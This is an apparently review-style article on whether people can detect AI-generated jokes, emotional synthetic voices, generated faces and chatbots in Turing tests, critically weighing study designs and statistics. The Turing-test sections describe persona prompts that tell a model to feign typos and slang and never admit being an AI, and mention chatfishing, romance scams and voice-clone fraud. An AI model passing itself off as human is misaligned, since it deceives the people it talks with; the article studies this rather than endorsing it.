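People might also treat humour itself as a sign of a human writer. Melis, Kabanova and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Human vs. AI-Generated Texts*, designed an experiment that could test this. They varied whether text messages contained humour, whether their emotional tone was positive, negative or neutral, and whether a person or an AI wrote them. The 212 participants rated how likely it was that a person wrote each message and explained how they decided.

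This design can show whether a joke only biases people towards judging any message as human, or helps them tell human messages from machine ones, perhaps because machine jokes aren't funny. But the one-page abstract in the conference proceedings gives no figures. It reports only that humour and emotion shape people's judgements, which would be true in either case.

IFLScience's *AI attempts improv comedy and it goes hilariously wrong* describes improvised shows in which one actor spoke lines from a program trained on film subtitles. Audiences correctly guessed which actor it was at all six performances, even though a person backstage had chosen the best of the program's replies.

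*The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live comedy with language models, describes later shows in which the improvisation troupe Improbotics put actors who only pretended to receive lines from an AI next to one who really did. The pretenders found ways to "sound like an AI", which confused the audience. Audiences can therefore get worse at telling human from machine humour because people are imitating machines, as well as the reverse, and a low score does not show which is the cause.

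### Tests with newer models

There seem to be no tests from 2026 of whether people can tell AI jokes, satire or cartoon captions from human ones. Krishna and Pfeiffer, in *Can You Tell Who's Funny?*, describe a planned study in which people would attribute jokes to a human, an AI or both together, but they have no results yet. In the nearest recent test, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish news articles by six language models from articles by people. This is a weak guide to jokes, because news has no punchline that a model could get wrong.

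Work on humour in 2026 has focused on predicting what audiences will like. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes the system that came first in English and Chinese in a joke-writing contest where people chose between competing jokes. The system generated many candidate jokes, then used a model of the audience's taste to select one.

Machines are also getting good at selecting jokes. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) reports that researchers at Koç University in Istanbul worked with a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* on a model that predicts which of two captions readers prefer. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people without expertise. A joke-writing system that can predict well what its audience likes could discard the weak jokes that helped people identify GPT-2's work, so old detection scores probably overstate how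 well people could recognise machine humour now.

| Test | Material | What the audience did | Asked who wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bower and Steyvers | Reddit and GPT-2 jokes | Rated and guessed | Yes, with both kinds of joke |
| Gorenz and Schwarz | Short answers, satirical headlines | Rated | No |
| Winters and Van der Stockt | Improvised jokes | Rated | Not reported |
| Witscript | Jokes about the news | Laughed | No |
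| Wu and colleagues | Memes | Rated | Not reported |
| Joshi | Short jokes | Rated; one group guessed | Yes, but with machine jokes only |
| Melis and colleagues | Text messages | Rated how human they seemed | Yes, but the abstract has no figures |

### Does a joke seem less funny if a machine wrote it?

In the GPT-2 experiment, people gave low ratings to jokes they attributed to the machine. Either they blamed the machine because they thought a joke was bad, or they enjoyed the joke less because they suspected the machine had written it. A second experiment by Bower and Steyvers helps decide between these explanations. They showed the same jokes to 83 new people with a label on each joke, and labelled every human joke "human" for some participants and "AI" for others. The human jokes averaged 2.83 with the human label and 2.77 with the AI label, practically no difference. People in the first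 experiment therefore probably suspected the machine because they disliked the jokes, rather than the reverse.

Joshi found a larger label effect. All the jokes were Claude's, and the group that had to guess the source rated them 3.34 out of 5. A group that knew they were Claude's rated them 2.93. Joshi attributes the difference to bias against AI, but the other results make that doubtful. A third group also rated only Claude's jokes, apparently with no label. It gave its first seven jokes an average of 2.88 and its last seven 3.15, while the guessers gave theirs 2.99 and 3.48. If hiding the source were enough to raise the ratings, the third group should have rated the jokes as highly as the guessers did. Differences between small groups of people, or the guessing task itself, may explain part of the gap.

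Doubts about a joke's origin can also hurt human comedians. In experiments reported on a conference poster, Gorenz (2024) found that the same jokes could seem less funny to people who knew the comedian had used writers. Knowing that a joke comes from a machine doesn't always make it less funny, however. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI stand-up comedian that joked about being an AI, and an audience of 32 found it funnier than an ordinary GPT comedian.

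Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *A funny companion*, looked for effects that ratings might miss. They used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of Mandarin speakers, and analysed data from 57 people. A computer script showed all participants puns from the same set of 90, but some believed that a person was sending the jokes and the others believed that an AI chatbot was. The chatbot group first chatted with GPT-4 for three minutes to make this convincing.

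Each pun gave a new meaning to a familiar four-character idiom. One idiom says that a heart longing to return home is like an arrow. The Mandarin for "return" sounds like the word for "turtle", so after a setup about a turtle, the idiom means that the turtle's heart is shaped like an arrow. For comparison, the researchers also used setups that left each idiom with its normal meaning. Participants had up to ten seconds to guess the punchline before it appeared, and then rated how funny it was.

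Puns scored 1.94 points more than the ordinary versions when they supposedly came from an AI, and 1.63 points more when they supposedly came from a person. That difference could be chance (p = 0.088). The brain recordings differed more clearly:

- The N400 is a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is usually deeper when the word doesn't fit its context. Puns deepened it by 1.31 microvolts when people thought the sender was human, but by only 0.26 when they thought it was an AI.
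- The late positive potential is a slower rise in voltage that accompanies emotional reactions and evaluation. Between 1 and 1.8 seconds after the punchline, puns raised it by 2.68 microvolts for the supposed AI and 0.27 for the supposed person.

Rao and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into working out an AI's pun and then reacted more strongly because they had expected little from it. But participants had just tried to guess the punchline, so the early signal may partly reflect how much they cared about guessing wrong. The late signal also responds to novelty and surprise, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean they were more amused.

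The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The main analysis treated readings from more than 40 electrodes per person as separate data points and gave p-values below 0.001. When the researchers averaged the readings from the electrodes at the front of the head, the difference in the late signal had a p-value of 0.021. The two groups were made up of different people, only 57 in all, so the finding needs to be repeated with a larger sample.

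The experiment did not test whether people could detect machine humour, because people had written or adapted the puns and the researchers told participants who was sending them. But it shows how rarely people question what they are told about a source. When the researchers later asked participants to say who had told the jokes, all but one person in the human group named a human. That person answered "a PC", which was closer to the truth than anyone else's answer, and the researchers excluded their data.

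## Can people hear or see that an expressed emotion is synthetic?

In the most direct test of emotional speech, listeners recognised most of the human voices but also mistook nearly half of the synthetic ones for human. Those synthetic voices date from 2022, and newer copies of real people's voices are harder to detect. The most detailed experiments on faces used images from 2023 and 2024. Angry synthetic faces were easier to detect than happy ones, whereas angry synthetic voices were the hardest to detect.

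Researchers can vary the emotion in speech without changing the words. "The package will arrive today" can sound delighted or frightened depending on its pitch, rhythm, loudness and timing, together called prosody.

### Acted anger and synthetic anger

In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) tested 75 Americans on one sentence, "Kids are talking by the door". Four actors and four synthetic voices from the commercial services Murf and Lovo each spoke it in neutral, happy, sad and angry tones. Participants first rated all 32 clips for attractiveness, with no mention of computers. The researchers then asked whether they had suspected that a computer produced some of the voices, and 76% said yes. Finally, participants sorted the clips into "human" and "AI", replaying them as often as they liked.

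Listeners correctly labelled 85.6% of the human clips and 55.2% of the synthetic clips. They could hear a difference (d′, a measure of discriminability, was about 1.2) but were clearly biased towards answering "human" (c was about 0.47). Half the clips were synthetic, so "AI" answers were correct about 79% of the time and "human" answers only 66%. Listeners who had suspected synthetic voices in the first part were no better at sorting them in the second.

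Individual listeners spotted between 19% and 100% of the synthetic clips. Older people did worse with both kinds of voice (the correlation between age and accuracy was −0.43). The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026), where two of the three researchers work, reports that its studies have repeatedly found that older adults hear computer-generated voices as more human than younger people do. The researchers don't yet know why.

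Synthetic voices were hardest to recognise when they sounded angry. Bruder and colleagues speculate that people still expect artificial voices to sound robotic, or at least unemotional, so an angry one seems human. If so, angry synthetic voices may become easier to recognise as people get used to expressive machines. The finding is shaky, because only four of the synthetic clips were meant to sound angry, and the analysis classified clips by the emotion participants heard. When the researchers used the intended emotion instead, happy voices also departed from the general pattern.

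The human clips in this test came from actors performing anger on request, and the researchers trimmed the breaths from the start of these recordings to match the synthetic clips. The experiment therefore shows how well people can tell synthetic anger from acted anger. Spontaneous anger may sound different from both.

### Fear, sadness and an unsteady voice

People can recognise the emotion in a voice without believing that the voice is human. Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, asked 38 listeners at a Chinese university to identify emotions in Mandarin speech. Two trained speakers and Seed-TTS, a speech generator, produced 20 everyday sentences in happy, sad, angry, frightened and neutral versions. To make the generated speech sound emotional, the researchers varied the punctuation and added interjections.

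Listeners identified the intended emotion in 79.8% of the human clips and 72.7% of the synthetic ones. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. The gap was largest for sadness (81.9% against 69.9%) and fear (69.5% against 61.1%), and small for anger and happiness. Listeners heard the emotions as equally intense in both kinds of voice. Fan and Liu suggest that sadness and fear depend on subtler changes in pitch and timing, which the generator reproduced less well.

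The American listeners also identified emotions more accurately in human voices (67%) than in synthetic ones (51.8%). That gap is harder to interpret because the commercial services' styles, such as "admiration" and "tired", did not exactly match the actors' happiness and sadness.

The listeners in China also rated how natural each clip sounded, from 1 (highly synthetic) to 7 (very natural or human-like). Human clips averaged about 5.5 and synthetic clips about 4.0. Naturalness ratings were associated with two small irregularities in the voice, jitter and shimmer.

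When someone speaks, the vocal folds in the throat open and close many times a second, and no two cycles are exactly alike. Jitter is the variation in length from one cycle to the next, and shimmer is the variation in strength. At 200 cycles a second, for example, successive cycles might last 5.02, 4.97 and 5.01 milliseconds. Nobody hears these differences one at a time, but too much variation makes a voice sound rough or hoarse, and too little can make it sound mechanically smooth.

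In the Mandarin clips, naturalness correlated with jitter at about 0.73 and with shimmer at about 0.76. Fan and Liu take this as a sign that slight unsteadiness makes a voice seem real, but the correlations are limited evidence for that. If the human clips had more jitter and also sounded more natural for some other reason, jitter and naturalness would correlate even if nobody noticed the jitter. A better test would be to add jitter to synthetic clips and check whether listeners then find them more human.

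The naturalness result is also suspiciously strong. The reported statistics imply that a typical listener's ratings of human and synthetic clips were about three standard deviations apart, enough to separate them almost perfectly. No other voice test described here shows a gap nearly that large. The researchers apparently saved the synthetic speech in a lower-quality audio format than the human recordings, which may have made it sound less natural for reasons unrelated to emotion.

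### The same recording with a different label

For their second study, Fan and Liu recruited 53 new listeners. They told 26 that all the clips were human and the other 27 that all were AI, but both groups heard a mixture. Each listener heard one angry, one happy, one neutral and one sad clip. The clips accompanied short scenarios, such as a speaker criticising a work project or asking for a donation.

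Listeners who believed the speaker was human rated trust about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and empathy about 1.3 points higher. They were also more willing to donate and to follow the speaker's advice.

The label changed trust most for angry clips, by 1.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for sad clips and 0.57 for happy ones. With about 26 people in each group, the exact sizes are uncertain. Perhaps anger from a colleague suggests something has gone wrong and the colleague cares about it, while anger from a machine seems pointless or manipulative. The study did not test this explanation.

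Listeners in the American experiment most often mistook a synthetic voice for a human one when it sounded angry, and anger was also the emotion for which the speaker's supposed identity mattered most in the Chinese experiment. If both results hold up, listeners are especially likely to trust an angry synthetic voice more than they would if they knew its source. Nobody has shown this in a single experiment, and the two studies used different languages and speech generators.

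### Generic voices and clones

Most voice experiments use ordinary sentences without deliberate emotion. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers made the synthetic voice. For a generic voice, the user chooses features such as sex, age and accent, and the system makes up a speaker to match. A clone copies a particular person from a sample of their speech.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* compared recordings of 40 real speakers with 40 generic synthetic voices and 40 voice clones. The researchers made both sets of synthetic voices with tools from the company ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech for each clone. In October 2024, one group of 50 British listeners heard the real speakers alongside the generic voices, and another group of 50 heard them alongside the clones.

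The first group called 81% of the real voices human and 41% of the generic ones. The second group called 62% of the real voices human and 58% of the clones, which gives a d′ of only 0.10. Both groups heard the same real recordings, but the second group called them human less often, apparently because the convincing clones made listeners doubt every voice.

A third group of 50 heard all three kinds together. They called 72% of the real voices human, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices. (The paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for telling the generic voices from the real ones, but that cannot be right, because these percentages give about 0.9.) Some clones sounded more real than the people they copied, though each voice had only one short recording.

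The first two groups also rated the voices for trustworthiness and dominance before anyone mentioned AI. The generic voices scored slightly higher than the real ones for trustworthiness (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and much higher for dominance (58.1 against 40.4). The listeners later identified most of these generic voices as AI, so a voice can sound trustworthy without sounding especially human. The emotional voices from 2022 appealed less to the American listeners, who found them less attractive than the actors' voices and were less keen to interact with them.

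Listeners were better at detecting clones in another large test. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Longer clips were easier to judge.

| Test | Synthetic voices | Real clips called human | Synthetic clips called human | d′ |
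|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruder and colleagues | Emotional, made in 2022 | 86% | 45% | 1.2 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* | Generic | 81% | 41% | 1.1 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* | Clones | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |

The d′ values in the table are calculated from the percentages so that the tests are comparable. For the generic voices, averaging each listener's own d′ gives a slightly higher value, 1.30.

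The two clone tests used the same company's cloning service but got quite different results, probably partly because of editing. The researchers in the British test removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings and regenerated any clones with obvious faults. Barrington and colleagues used recordings that people had made of themselves at their own computers, including spontaneous answers to questions. They also played their listeners two examples of each kind of voice before the test. Replacing faulty clones is realistic, because a fraudster can do the same. But real callers breathe and hesitate, and removing those sounds from the human recordings takes away cues that listeners could otherwise use.

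A separate experiment by Barrington and colleagues is more relevant to a phone call from someone the listener knows. They played pairs of clips to 304 other people and asked whether both came from the same speaker, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, participants said "same" about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two different people for the same speaker, even though the researchers had picked people with similar voices. A clone can therefore pass as a particular person, although these listeners did not know the speakers well.

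### Does emotion give the machine away?

The table offers little evidence that synthetic voices are easier to recognise when they express emotion, though emotional speech should give them more chances to go wrong. Listeners separated emotional synthetic voices from human ones about as well as they did generic synthetic voices reading plain sentences. But the emotional voices dated from about two years earlier than the generic ones. If speech generators improved in that time, newer emotional voices might be harder to recognise than the table suggests.

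Comparing neutral and emotional voices within one experiment avoids this problem, but only one of the tests allows it. In that test, the American listeners heard every voice in a neutral tone and three emotional ones. The perceived emotion made no overall difference to their accuracy, though anger made the synthetic voices harder to spot.

Korean listeners could also tell human from AI voices fairly well in emotional speech. In a 2026 experiment by Yoon, Oh and Kent, included in Ramos's review of detection studies, 36 listeners identified the type of voice correctly in 75.4% of trials. If half the clips were synthetic, that means a d′ of at least 1.4, and more if the listeners favoured one answer. This is slightly better than the American result, but the overall percentage does not show which emotions made the voices easier to identify.

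Listeners' native language also affects how well they detect synthetic voices. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese on clips in the style of audiobooks and interviews. Overall accuracy was only 59.1%, but people did better in their own language. Similarly, the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics reports that people who didn't know German found synthetic German voices more human than native speakers did, though they could still generally distinguish them from real ones. Someone listening to a foreign language can hear that a speaker is upset but may miss that the stress is on the wrong word.

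*AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test of which expressive voices listeners preferred. Askable Labs compared nine speech generators with recordings from real research interviews. Three hundred people each judged 15 pairs without knowing which voice was which. They cared more about whether the emotion fitted than about whether the voice sounded human.

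As with the compassion ratings for written replies, this preference doesn't show that listeners mistook the machines for people. The human speakers were also at a disadvantage because they were recorded answering an interviewer's questions, not trying to give an expressive performance.

### Faces with an emotion

In the first study of *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Lawrence (2025) asked 138 students to label 288 images of faces as real or AI-generated. The images showed Asian, Black and white men and women looking angry, frightened, happy or sad.

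The real faces came from a research collection of photographs of people who had practised posing each expression. In November 2023, the researchers used the image generator Leonardo.Ai to make the synthetic faces from photographs in that collection. Image generators are often trained on more pictures of white people than of others, so the researchers adjusted Leonardo.Ai separately for every combination of emotion, gender and race. Two raters then chose the most realistic images.

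The students recognised the synthetic faces well overall. Angry faces were the easiest to recognise as synthetic, followed by frightened and then happy ones. Lawrence had suggested beforehand that generators may learn from more smiling faces than angry or frightened ones, which would make their smiles more realistic. The result fits that idea, although the pattern varied too much between groups to support a simple rule about emotion.

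Race made a more consistent difference. Synthetic white faces were generally harder to recognise than synthetic Asian or Black ones, despite the adjustments to the generator. Synthetic Asian men were easier to recognise than synthetic Asian women for all four emotions. Among synthetic Black faces, angry men were easier to recognise than angry women, but happy women were easier to recognise than happy men.

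The students were also biased towards labelling white men "real" and everyone else "AI-generated", so they were probably more likely to mistake real photographs of women and people of colour for AI-generated images.

The finer comparisons need caution because each combination of emotion, gender and race had only six synthetic images. One badly drawn mouth could noticeably change the result for, say, sad Asian women. Testing more students would not solve this, because they would all see the same six pictures.

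More recent face tests suggest that people have limited ability to spot synthetic faces. Ramos includes two from 2026. In one, 166 adults did worse than chance at identifying AI-generated faces. In the other, 250 adults were right 61% of the time, and some were consistently better than others. Differences in image generators and picture selection may explain much of the gap between these results and the Ottawa students' success.

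### Reading the emotion in a synthetic face

Lawrence then tested whether synthetic faces convey the intended emotion, using new images from February 2024. This time the researchers picked the synthetic faces that people had most often mistaken for real in a trial run. They showed these faces and real photographs to 450 students without mentioning AI. The students rated how strongly each face expressed each of six emotions, and an answer counted as correct if the intended emotion got the highest rating.

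Students generally recognised happiness and anger better in real faces, and most synthetic expressions seemed less intense. They recognised sadness better in synthetic faces, perhaps because the real people in the photographs had to pose it with an open mouth, making their expressions unusually hard to read. In the Mandarin experiment, by contrast, sadness was one of the emotions that synthetic voices conveyed worst.

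Angry Black women were another exception. Students recognised anger more accurately in the synthetic faces than in the photographs, and rated it as more intense. Lawrence attributes this to the stereotype of the "angry Black woman", which the generator may have learned from its training images. A third study asked for first impressions of happy and angry faces and found signs of the same stereotype. An emotion can be easier to recognise in a synthetic face because the generator has exaggerated it, so a clear expression is not evidence that a real person's would look the same.

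Belief also affects how people perceive faces, but apparently not in the same way as voices. Lawrence describes a 2023 experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues in which every face was real but participants believed that some were fake. Smiles they believed were fake seemed less intense and took longer to judge, but the belief did not affect how they judged angry faces. For the Mandarin voices, the label had its largest effect on trust when the speaker was angry. The experiments measured different reactions, so a person might see just as much anger in a face they believe is fake and still trust it less.

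Video shows how an expression starts, changes and fades, which a still photograph cannot. The research on video that Barrington and colleagues summarise gives mixed results. In some studies, people did only slightly better than chance with videos of someone talking. In a large study of fabricated political speeches, they were right at least 80% of the time. Viewers of political speeches often know the speaker and may notice when the words are out of character, so the higher figure doesn't show that they could recognise a synthetic expression on a stranger's face.

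## Can people tell during a live conversation?

In text chats of about five minutes, people who know that a machine may be present can barely tell a well-prompted GPT-4 from a person. They pick its successor GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they pick the actual human. People who aren't warned may do much worse, though the evidence comes from one small study. Hardly anyone has studied contact that lasts for weeks.

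In a live conversation, each reply has to suit what the other person has just said, whereas a condolence letter only has to suit the occasion. If someone mentions that their dog has died and then jokes about the vet's bill, the partner has to notice the change of mood, because a solemn reply that would have been right a minute earlier would now sound odd. A judge trying to tell whether the partner is human can also return to an earlier detail or ask for an opinion. But a conversation also lets the machine copy the judge's tone and respond to awkward questions by asking the judge the same thing.

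### One partner at a time

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of these Turing tests with language models.

For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test in which each judge talked to one partner and then said whether it was human. Judges identified GPT-4 as human in 49.7% of games and real people as human in 66%. The GPT-4 figure is for the most successful prompt, so luck may have raised it.

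*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes the next experiment, a controlled trial with five-minute chats. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67%. That gives a d′ of about 0.34, so if half the partners had been machines, the judges would have been right about 57% of the time. The title slightly overstates the result, since the published version (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges called GPT-4 human significantly less often than they did real people.

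### A person and a machine side by side

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's three-party design. The judge had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and knew there was one of each. After five minutes, the judge had to choose the human. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them San Diego students and the rest from an online research panel.

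The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without a "persona" prompt, an instruction to adopt a particular human character and way of writing. They included the older GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA for comparison.

| Test | Machine | Judges took the machine for human | Judges took the person for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% |
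| One partner, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| Side by side, 2025 | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Side by side, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Side by side, 2025 | Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| Side by side, 2025 | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| Side by side, 2025 | ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| Side by side, 2025 | GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The last two columns add up to 100% only in the side-by-side test, where calling one partner human means calling the other a machine.

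The persona prompt doubled how often judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. Without the prompt, judges identified the real person in 64% of games, close to the 60% or so that the 2024 result for GPT-4 would predict for a side-by-side test. With it, they were right only 27% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so they must have noticed some difference between the two partners and taken it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

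The students did slightly better than the online panel. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this is because student judges and witnesses could ask each other about campus life and other shared experiences.

The final version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems reached at least 50% when suitably prompted. UC San Diego reports that models could also pass in a separate replication that extended the chats to 15 minutes. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a model released that year.

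### Were the judges trying?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that these tests are too easy for the machine. Participants alternated between judge and witness, received no bonus for correct answers and were not quizzed on whether they understood the task. The median side-by-side conversation had only about eight messages, four from each side, which leaves little room for probing. Nearly a quarter of the judges picked ELIZA as the human instead of the actual person.

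The ELIZA result suggests that some judges were careless, but carelessness cannot explain GPT-4.5's score. Judges who guess will choose the machine as the human half the time, so guessing pulls every score towards 50%, and GPT-4.5 scored above that. Suppose that every attentive judge recognised ELIZA and the rest guessed. Then 46% of the judges were guessing. If the same share guessed in the games with GPT-4.5, the attentive judges must have chosen it about 93% of the time, so its score would have been higher if every judge had been attentive.

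Rahimov and colleagues also object that a score above 50% means the experiment went wrong, because no imitation of a human can be more human than the original. But the judges were comparing both partners with their own idea of how people chat, and a machine can fit that idea better than a student who is tired or gives one-word answers. The objection is still partly fair, because a side-by-side test measures how convincing both the human and the machine are, and these humans had little reason to make an effort.

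The team compared a simple test with a stricter one, using the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both. In the simple test, people recruited online chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the stricter test, the judge chatted with a person and the model side by side for five minutes. The person was there to help the judge spot the model, and both people earned a bonus if the judge succeeded.

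With no special prompt, 68% of judges identified the model in the simple test and 93% in the stricter one. When the model was prompted to pose as a person, the figures were 44% and 71%. Its instructions were to include occasional typing errors, hesitation, sarcasm, slang and personal anecdotes, and never to admit to being an AI.

These comparisons are less informative than they look. The stricter version changed the length, the format, the pay and the human partner's role at once, so any of these could have made the difference. Everyone in the simple test talked to a machine, so its "accuracy" is just the share of people who answered "AI". Joshi's test of jokes has the same problem. The 71% comes from 31 judges, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 84%. The model is also about 400 times smaller than the Llama model that passed in San Diego, yet it fooled more than half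 of the people in the simple test.

Practice might help judges, but the evidence conflicts. In the 2023 online test, people who knew more about language models were more accurate, and so were people who had played more games, though good players may simply have kept playing. Rahimov and colleagues report that judges in the side-by-side experiments became less accurate over their eight rounds.

### Tone, humour and mistakes

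When Jones and Bergen asked the judges in their 2023 test to explain their verdicts, 35% of the reasons concerned linguistic style and 27% concerned social and emotional traits. Knowledge and reasoning mattered less, and the 2024 experiment led to the same conclusion. Judges seem to have paid more attention to whether their partner sounded like a person than to how intelligent it seemed.

Jones attributes the later models' success to the same qualities, saying that a well-prompted model can show the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" of a person. Bergen adds that the models succeeded by making mistakes as a human would. This is plausible, since a machine that answers everything instantly and correctly would look suspicious. But a persona prompt changes tone, personality and errors together, so the experiments show that the combination works but not how much a joke or a spelling mistake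 contributes.

The judges' explanations can't settle this either. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, points out that such explanations can suggest which traits matter but not establish which ones do. A judge might decide based on a vague impression and then mention the partner's dry humour because it is easy to describe.

Asking about humour might also help. In the stricter test by Rahimov and colleagues, most judges talked about the weather or their day, or asked outright whether they were talking to a bot. A few chose less usual subjects, including humour, logic puzzles and human experience, and they were right 83% of the time. That seems to be five out of six conversations, which is only enough to justify a proper test.

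### Spoken conversation

Machines are much less likely to pass as human in speech than in writing. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations in English and Chinese. In English, judges called the human speakers human 87% of the time, compared with 31% for Kimi-K1.5, the most convincing conversational system, and 26% for GPT-4o. The gap between people and these systems corresponds to a d′ of at least 1.6, compared with 0.34 for written chats with GPT-4. In Chinese, the rates were 70% for people and 23% for the best conversational system.

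Two programs that only turn text into speech did somewhat better, at 38% in English and 37% in Chinese. These programs do not have to decide what to say, so the conversational systems may have done worse partly because of their words, not only their voices.

### The effect of a warning

Everyone in the San Diego experiments knew that their partner might be a machine. *AI or human?* (Kober, Streit and Wood, 2026) compared people who knew this with people who didn't. Women talked with a virtual avatar controlled by either an AI chatbot or a human experimenter. According to the review by Ramos, women who were told beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified it with about 85% accuracy. Those who were told nothing, and had to say afterwards what they had been talking to, scored 52%.

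A warning could help people gather better evidence, by leading them to ask testing questions and watch for odd replies, or it could simply make them consider "AI" as an answer. Either explanation would fit the figures. An unbiased judge who scores 85% has a d′ of about 2.1. A judge with the same ability who called only 4% of the chatbots "AI", and none of the humans, would score 52%. The unwarned women may have been unable to hear any difference, or it may not have occurred to most of them that a machine could be involved. Separate figures for the chatbot and the experimenter would help to decide between these explanations.

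The sample was also very small. Ramos lists 21 women but does not say how many were in each group. If each group had 21 women and each woman gave one verdict, the gap between 85% and 52% would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.01). If the two groups had 21 women in total, chance would be a reasonable explanation (p is about 0.08). All the participants were women, and the human partner was an experimenter, who may not talk to participants as another stranger would.

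The direction of the result is still believable, because people rarely look for something they don't expect. The study is worth repeating with more people, using the design of an older one. In *A truly human interface* (2015), researchers told 41 adults only that they were studying how strangers talk when they first meet. Each participant then talked with a chatbot for ten minutes. Half heard its words spoken by a graduate student sitting opposite them, and the others read them on a screen. Repeating this with a current model, and adding a group who really did talk to a stranger, would show how often people become suspicious without prompting.

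### From minutes to weeks

A five-minute test with an alert judge doesn't reliably predict whether someone who suspects nothing would notice, over weeks of messages, that they were talking to a machine. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the published tests are short, use text and involve strangers. They measure only whether a machine can pass as a person, so they don't show whether it could pass as a particular friend.

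In principle, more time should help a judge. If each chat with GPT-4 gave independent evidence and the judge combined it perfectly, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of chats, from 0.34 after one to about 1.1 after ten. Real chats with the same partner provide less evidence than that, because the same habits recur. With GPT-4.5 using its persona, more chats would mislead the judge further. If the judge takes the machine's manner as a sign of humanity, ten chats will make the judge more confident in the wrong answer, unless something new turns up, such as a contradiction or a forgotten promise.

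There is little experimental evidence that a few more minutes of conversation make much difference. Rahimov and colleagues describe two other studies in which people recognised versions of GPT-4 in 97% of conversations with no time limit, and in nine out of ten that lasted about seven minutes. But those studies also differed from the San Diego ones in ways other than length. *Human or Machine?* compared shorter and longer conversations within one test and found no significant difference. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found none. Its participants read two group discussions and picked out the human one 61% of the time, but they could not ask questions.

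Minutes are also a crude measure of how much evidence a judge has. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 92 people talked to a chatbot called HeartBot for an average of 13 minutes, but the conversations averaged only about 83 words. 34% of the participants took the chatbot for a human. People who rated its messages as more human were more likely to think a human had written them.

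Someone who suspects nothing also behaves differently from a judge in a Turing test. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that an AI partner created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who believed they were talking to an AI wrote less and engaged less. So an unsuspecting person is likely to tell the model more about themselves than a judge would, and to feel closer to it as a result. That closeness may make them less inclined to question whether they are talking to a human.

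Only one experiment seems to have followed unsuspecting people over weeks of contact, and that study, of automated romance scams, is mainly about trust. Such contact already happens outside the laboratory. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes "chatfishing", in which people on dating apps use AI to write to prospective partners and secure dates. A phone call might expose a fully automated correspondent, given how poorly machines did in the speech tests, but it would not expose a chatfisher, who is a person and can answer the phone.

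## Which cues give simulated emotion away, and how long do they last?

Language models tend to do the same things in the same order when they write sympathetic replies. Software can detect this and other differences from human writing, but readers mostly rely on other cues. They take warmth, personal detail and easy reading as signs of a human writer, although models can produce all three. A few people who often write with language models are far better at telling model writing from human writing, at least with articles. It is unclear how long the current cues will last, because models, prompts and audiences are changing and researchers have rarely repeated the same test.

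### The order of a sympathetic reply

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, broke sympathetic replies down into ten "tactics". Seven of them matter most for recognising a model's reply:

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction, such as "I'm so sorry" |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates what the other person said or feels |
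| Validation | V | Calls the feeling normal or reasonable |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's character or ability |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do |
| Information | I | Offers facts or resources |
| Reappraisal | R | Suggests another way to see the situation |

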